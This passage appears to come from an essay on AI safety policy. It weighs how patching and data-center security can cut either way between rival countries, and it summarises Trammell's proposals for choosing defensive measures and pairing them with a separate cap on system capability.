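These judgments depend on how a measure is used. The warning applies more strongly to patching if one country privately fixes its own specialized systems while learning how to attack its rival's. It applies less strongly to protecting data centers if the country aims to keep criminals from stealing a dangerous model and lets outsiders check what it is building.

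Trammell suggests choosing safety measures that developers cannot exploit until much later, and that help more with systems already close to release than with the most dangerous ones. He also prefers measures that people underrate, unlike the shelters that advertisements oversold in 1961. He also suggests combining safety work with a limit on how capable a system may be. A government that used resilience scores could set this limit separately from them, so that better defenses would make a city safer without allowing developers to release anything more dangerous.
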